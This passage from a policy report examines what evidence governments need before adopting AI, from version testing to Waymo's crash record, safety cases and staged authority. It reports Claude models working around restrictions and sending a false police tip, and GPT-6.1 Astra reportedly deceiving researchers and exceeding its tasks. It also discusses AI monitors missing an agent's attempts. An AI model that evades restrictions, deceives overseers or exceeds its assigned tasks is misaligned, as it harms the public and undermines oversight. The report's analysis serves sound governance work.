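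Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose a disease that scars the lungs, has been through this process. Version 2 also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 detected 44.6% of those with the disease and version 1 detected 41.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's targets, a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%, and to be no more than ten points worse than version 1 on either measure. The ten-point margin is generous, because a version that detected only 32% of those with the disease would have been within it.

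Few makers use such plans so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices the FDA authorised in 2024 had one.

Public agencies could adopt the most useful part of the FDA's approach, setting the pass mark before anyone sees the new version. But a change plan has to keep a device within its intended use, so it suits a class of uses better than an assistant as a whole. A device maker also controls when its device changes, whereas the vendor of a rented language model may replace it without telling the agency. The contract therefore has to require notice and keep the old version available during testing. According to TAIRC, OMB's purchasing memo encourages terms that let agencies return to the old version if a new one performs badly.

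Britain is still working out its rules for AI in health care. In September 2026 the medicines regulator published recommendations from the *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), with a government response to follow. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence disagreed that current regulation was sufficient, though people who answer such calls are seldom typical. The commission's deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, says in the UK government's *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* that patients want to know when AI is in use, that it supports clinicians instead of replacing them, and who is accountable if it goes wrong, but a hospital could meet all three demands with a tool that does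 not help patients.

### Testing each version against the last

An agency that already has good evidence for one version does not have to prove that the next is better. It can run a non-inferiority test, like the one in the Swedish mammography trial, to check that the new version is not worse by more than a set margin. If both versions make mistakes at rate p and the margin is m, the number of cases in each group is

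n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / m².

The 1.645 limits the risk of passing a version that is worse by the full margin to 5%, in a one-sided test. The 0.84 gives an equally good version an 80% chance of passing. For an error rate of 8% and a margin of two percentage points,

n = 6.18 × 0.1472 / 0.0004 ≈ 2,270.

In an office that makes 100,000 decisions a year, a margin of two percentage points could mean up to 2,000 extra mistakes. Halving the margin would require testing four times as many cases.

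The agency can avoid most of this work by running both versions on the same cases, as the developers of Fibresolve did. It then learns only from cases that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up 4% of cases, it needs 6.18 × 0.04 / 0.0004 ≈ 620 cases in total, instead of 4,540. The housing office from the earlier example could use claims its staff have already reviewed and finish within days of receiving a new version.

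Fast approval matters because new versions are often better. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 50% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74%. An agency that took a year to approve the newer version would leave its staff with a much less reliable tool for that year.

If an agency compares each version only with the one before it, small losses can add up. Five updates that each add 1.5 points to the error rate would raise it from 8% to 15.5%, although no single update exceeds the two-point margin. The FDA prevents this by having makers compare every modified version with the unmodified one. An agency can do the same, even after the vendor withdraws the approved version, if it has kept that version's answers to a fixed set of cases. Repeated tests also give bad versions more chances to pass. If a vendor submitted ten versions that were each two points worse than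 the approved one, the chance that at least one would pass would be 40%.

These tests measure only accuracy, and a more accurate version may not improve results. Suppose a model makes mistakes in 8% of cases and officials catch half of them, so 4% of decisions are wrong. A new version makes mistakes in only 5% of cases, but officials come to trust it and catch only a fifth of them, so 4% of decisions are still wrong.

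A standing trial can detect whether an AI assistant's benefits change as it is updated. The agency using it would always handle a random 5% of cases without the assistant and compare the results with the rest, whichever version was in use. This would test the service the agency is paying for, including its updates. An office with 100,000 cases a year would have 5,000 in the comparison group. The British government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* recommends a similar approach, with quick studies after each change and regular studies of longer-term results.

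Some changes should still trigger a fresh assessment. TAIRC lists new model versions, revised instructions to the model, altered safety filters, different search sources and new subcontractors as changes that may invalidate earlier tests. A full reassessment seems excessive for a new version that passes the comparison, but it makes more sense when the assistant gains a new ability, such as web search, when staff use it for a different class of task, or when officials suddenly correct far fewer of its drafts. A time limit on each assessment is also useful, because agencies will miss some changes. The General Services Administration requires some systems to register again every year.

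### When a drafting tool starts deciding cases

The VA gives its staff two general chat tools, Copilot Chat and its own VA GPT, and allows staff to enter patients' information. The inspector general's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026) examined how clinicians used them. In a sample of prompts shared by staff, the most common clinical tasks were drafting notes and summarising a patient's care. An earlier memo, *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), noted that staff could use the output to support medical decisions and copy it into a patient's record.

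The department had not classed either tool as high-impact. Its leaders compared the tools to search engines and said that users were responsible for checking the results. But it did class Ambient AI Scribe, a specialised tool for drafting clinical notes, as high-impact, which meant testing it before use. The department was applying its rules to the product, although the risk came from the use, so a doctor could get much the same note from a tool with safeguards or from one without them.

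The VA's inspector general described a risk to patients but did not count injuries. The VA would have had trouble counting them because it could not identify AI-written notes in its records or measure how widely clinicians used the tools. According to FedScoop, the inspectors also thought the department's efforts to cut bureaucratic oversight, in line with OMB's policy, might have made it more vulnerable. The VA has since agreed to assess whether the chat tools are high-impact and to monitor AI-related risks through its patient safety programmes.

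There is a good case for light rules on drafting. The Copilot trials showed that licences are cheap, most errors in an email do little harm, and an agency that required a trial for every kind of memo would probably drive its staff to unapproved tools. But staff can move from drafting to deciding without anyone planning it. A caseworker who asks for a summary of a tenant's appeal may next ask whether the appeal should succeed, and then paste in the answer. Even the summary can determine the outcome if it leaves out the tenant's disability.

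Rules for drafting tools can stay light if the agency checks what staff use them for. VA staff had shared 135 prompts in an internal application, 79 of them clinical, but the department did not evaluate them centrally. It could have tested the most popular prompts as it would test a small product, and approved the versions that worked. Labels on AI-written text would let the department trace errors.

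An agency can also have reviewers with the right clearance read a random sample of prompts. If none of 500 prompts asks for a decision about a person, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.6% on the true share. At an agency whose staff enter 50,000 prompts a day, that could still mean 300 such requests a day. The sample should therefore be larger in offices that decide cases, and a single request for a decision should trigger a closer look at that office.

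## What proof of safety would more capable and autonomous systems need?

When a caseworker pastes an AI assistant's answer into a decision letter, a person still has to send the letter. An *AI agent*, by contrast, carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as opening files, filling in forms and sending payments, without a person approving each one. A trial can show that an agent improves results on average, but it provides much less evidence about rare, very damaging actions.

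### Why average benefit does not settle safety

Suppose a benefits agency lets an AI agent run its payments, which saves £5 million a year. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent corrupts the payment records in a way that costs £400 million to repair. The expected loss from such a failure is £8 million a year, so the agency would be better off without the agent. But a one-year trial has a 98% chance of passing without a failure, and the agency would then measure a saving of £5 million and adopt the agent. Even over ten years, there is an 82% chance that no such failure occurs.

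Adding more cases to the trial would not help, because one failure affects all of them. An agency that pays 100,000 people for a year learns a lot about ordinary mistakes, but it observes only once whether the records survive. By the rule of three, ruling out an annual risk above 2% would take about 150 years of use without a failure.

A hundred agencies could collect 150 years of experience in 18 months, but only if their failures were independent. Suppose 50 agencies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. Together they can expect an average of one failure every two years, whether they use different systems or the same one. If the failures are independent, the chance that more than five agencies fail in the same year is about one in 90,000. If all 50 use one model and the fault is in that model, there is a 1% chance each year that they all fail together, and no agency could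 then borrow staff from its neighbours. *Humanity's First Exam* found that different models often fail the same questions, so buying from several vendors helps less than one might expect. Simple software can fail in this way too, as Robodebt did.

A system may also behave differently in tests than in use, because tests never reproduce working conditions exactly and a capable system can respond to the differences. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence about an autonomous system than about a simple one, and repeating the same tests does not solve the problem. An agency has to limit what the system can do and keep checking it after adoption.

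### What Waymo's safety record covers

Driverless cars probably have the best outcome evidence of any AI that acts alone in public. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, had covered 271 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with human drivers' in the same places, adjusting for injury crashes that people do not report to the police. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. Over the whole distance, that is about 182 injury crashes instead of 1,023, or 82% fewer.

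Waymo is assessing its own product, but it publishes its data, and outside researchers have found similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes.

On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the driverless freeway service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). On 5 November, three of the cars had driven into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions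 on Route 101, and it also paused freeway rides in other states while it evaluated its performance (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The ban is consistent with the crash record. The 82% figure covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison. It also counts only crashes that injure someone, so a car that drives through a crew of road workers without touching them is not counted.

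Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven enough miles to detect a difference from human drivers. If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 7% chance of no fatal crash in 271 million miles. Waymo also pools results across software versions, so if a new version doubled the injury rate over the latest 10 million miles, the overall reduction would fall only from about 82% to 81.5%.

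| Evidence | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's crash data | Injuries on surface streets, averaged over all software versions | Freeways, deaths and the newest version on its own |
| IIHS study | An outside check on crash rates | Very rare failures |
| Incident and recall reports | Particular failures, including those that hurt nobody | How many closures the cars handle correctly |
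| Proof that California wants | Whether the cars reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards | Situations that nobody thinks to test |

The freeway failures were also correlated. In June, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 of its cars over a software fault that could take them into closed freeway lanes (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). Some had driven past signs saying that a ramp was closed (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). Waymo had paused freeway rides in May and resumed them later in the year. After the November ban, it announced another recall (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*).

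California's ban covered freeways but left surface streets open, so Waymo lost permission only where its evidence was weakest. One fault can affect the whole fleet, and an earlier fix had already failed. One could still argue that the state gave too much weight to incidents that injured nobody. People also drive into closed lanes, and the department's stated reasons do not compare the cars' rate with theirs. Waymo cites a RAND Corporation study in which releasing driverless cars only slightly safer than people prevented more harm than waiting for much safer ones. That argument is strong where the crash data apply, but nobody yet knows whether the cars are safer on freeways.

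### What two AI developers found in 2026

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one version, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

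An adoption gate at the Philadelphia police would not have prevented this, because the tip came from a system that someone else was running. The delay also matters, because if an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, it will take about six harmful actions in two months. An agency that expects to correct an agent's mistakes has to know how quickly it would find them.

Anthropic had also assessed some earlier incidents during cybersecurity exercises. It concluded that Claude had stayed focused on the assigned exercises, had not hidden what it did, and was unlikely to misbehave in this way in ordinary use. That may well be right for an office that drafts letters, but it is less reassuring for a government security team that wants an agent to attack the team's own networks to find weaknesses, because that work closely resembles the exercises.

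In the other event, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before any agency could use it. The company had planned to release the model in October but changed course after alignment tests, which check whether a model does what people intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

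Gangwar adds that people expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. An agency that compared the two by how many cases they finished might therefore have preferred the one that failed its safety tests. The developer's own gate worked in this case, but OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. An agency can't assume that every vendor would hold back a product that failed its tests when it was about to sell it.

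### What government institutes test

Government experts at Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test advanced models, sometimes before release. They mainly examine whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon, how much it can do on its own, and how easily users can get around its safeguards.

In December 2026, for example, the British institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. The test therefore shows what the models can do, not how often they would do damage by mistake in a benefits office.

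None of the American, Canadian, British or EU purchasing rules described earlier requires an institute to test a model before an agency uses it. Requiring such a test for any model that will act on its own would be sensible but not enough by itself, because the danger also depends on which files the model can open and which payments it can make.

The results can still affect what an agency has to prove. If a model cannot break into a network, ordinary passwords may be enough to keep it out of files it should not see. Once an institute has shown that the model can break in, the agency needs stronger barriers or evidence that the model would not try.

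### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe for a stated use. Nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. Waymo uses one to explain why its cars are safe enough to drive without a human driver, and it describes crash data as a later check on that judgement.

Suppose the housing office from the earlier example wants an agent that finds underpaid tenants and corrects their payments. Its main claim could be that the agent will never leave a tenant with less rent money than before, and will overpay by no more than £10,000 in total before staff stop it. The office could support this with four smaller claims:

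- The payment system rejects any instruction from the agent to cut or stop a payment. Engineers have tried to get one through and failed.
- The payment system accepts at most 50 increases a day from the agent, each a single payment of up to £20.
- Staff notice a run of wrong increases within ten days. Managers have planted errors to check this.
- Staff can switch the agent off and go back to random checks the same day, as they have done in a drill.

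The largest possible loss is then

50 increases × £20 × 10 days = £10,000.

This holds even if every increase is wrong, so the office only has to prove that the limits work, which is much easier than proving that the agent is reliable. The agent must have no way to change the limits, because Claude mostly worked around restrictions in the cases that Anthropic reported. The council would also have to promise not to reclaim the extra money, because sudden demands for repayment did great harm in the Dutch childcare scandal.

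A safety case is weaker when its safeguards can fail together. Suppose an agent tries something dangerous once every 100 days, and a second AI model monitors it. If the monitor misses 1% of these attempts, for reasons unrelated to what caused them, one will get through about every 27 years. If the monitor tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and misses half of the attempts, one will get through about every 200 days. An agency should test the monitor on the agent's actual mistakes and include some safeguards that do not use AI.

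The use that a safety argument covers matters as much as the argument itself. In its 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic argues that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. The report mostly leaves out harm that people cause on purpose and some lesser failings, such as flattering users. The report is useful, but a council could not rely on it to show that an agent will pay tenants correctly.

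Another weakness of safety cases is that the organisation seeking approval usually writes them. They can also miss hazards that nobody thought of. Outside reviewers with the power to refuse approval would help, as would stating in advance which events would disprove each claim. For example, if a self-driving car enters a closed freeway after its maker has said that the fault is fixed, the maker should lose permission to operate on freeways until it has new evidence. This is roughly what happened in California.

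### Giving a system authority in stages

An agency can start an agent on work where mistakes do little harm and give it more authority as evidence accumulates. In the housing office, this could work as follows.

| Stage | What the agent may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggest corrections, which an official makes | A trial in which more tenants get the right amount |
| Reversible action | Make small increases within the daily limit | Low error rates as an adviser, and proof that the limits work |
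| Wider powers | Reduce payments after giving tenants notice | A safety case that outside reviewers have accepted, and proof that tenants can appeal in time |

Some agents should never reach the last stage. If the office gains little by letting the agent reduce payments, it has no reason to accept the extra risk to tenants.

An action is reversible only if someone finds the mistake while it can still be undone. A bank may be able to recall a payment for a few days, but that doesn't help if the office takes two months to find its mistakes. Many actions that look minor cannot be undone, such as sending a tip to the police or telling an employer that someone is under investigation. Delaying each action before it takes effect can help if someone uses that time to check it. Asking an official to approve every action is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because Green found that people seldom check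 algorithms reliably.

Good performance at one stage is only partial evidence of how a system will perform at the next. Waymo tested its cars on closed courses and then in phases on public roads, but their long record on city streets did not show how they would handle a closed freeway. Each stage therefore needs tests of whatever is new about it. Expanding in stages did limit the consequences, because Waymo was offering freeway rides in only five of its 15 areas when it paused them.

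The agency should also be able to move an agent back a stage quickly. If the agent gets a new model version or a new power, or does something unexplained, the agency could return it to giving advice until someone has investigated. If moving the agent back would stop payments to thousands of people, the agency has given it too much authority too soon.

### Resilience instead of gates

Some researchers would put more effort into withstanding failures than into keeping bad systems out. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge governments to reform their institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast it affects society will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on its capabilities.

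There is a good case for putting resilience ahead of pre-adoption gates. A gate covers only the systems an agency chooses to adopt, but a false tip or a cyberattack can come from anyone's AI system. A gate also depends on predicting what will go wrong. Backups, trained staff and a working appeals process help whatever the cause, including faults in ordinary software.

For rare failures, resilience can be worth more than any trial. In the payments example, the agent saved £5 million a year but had an expected loss of £8 million. Suppose the agency spends £2 million a year on separate records and staff who can take over, which reduces the cost of a failure from £400 million to £40 million. The expected loss falls to £0.8 million, and the agent is now worth

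5 − 0.8 − 2 = £2.2 million a year.

The agency did not need a very precise estimate of the 2% risk, because the agent would still be worth £1 million a year if the risk were 5%.

But an institution can recover long before the people it harmed do, as Michigan's benefit claimants found. For frequent harms like theirs, a small test beforehand costs far less than repairing the damage. Kapoor also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, which puts the burden of proof on developers, so someone can value resilience and still require evidence before adoption.

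Adopting AI can also make an agency less able to cope when the system fails. The agency saves money by letting experienced staff go, and those who remain get less practice at the work. To protect against this, approval could depend partly on having a working fallback. The agency could show that it has one by turning the agent off for a day each year, without warning its staff, and checking that all payments still go out.
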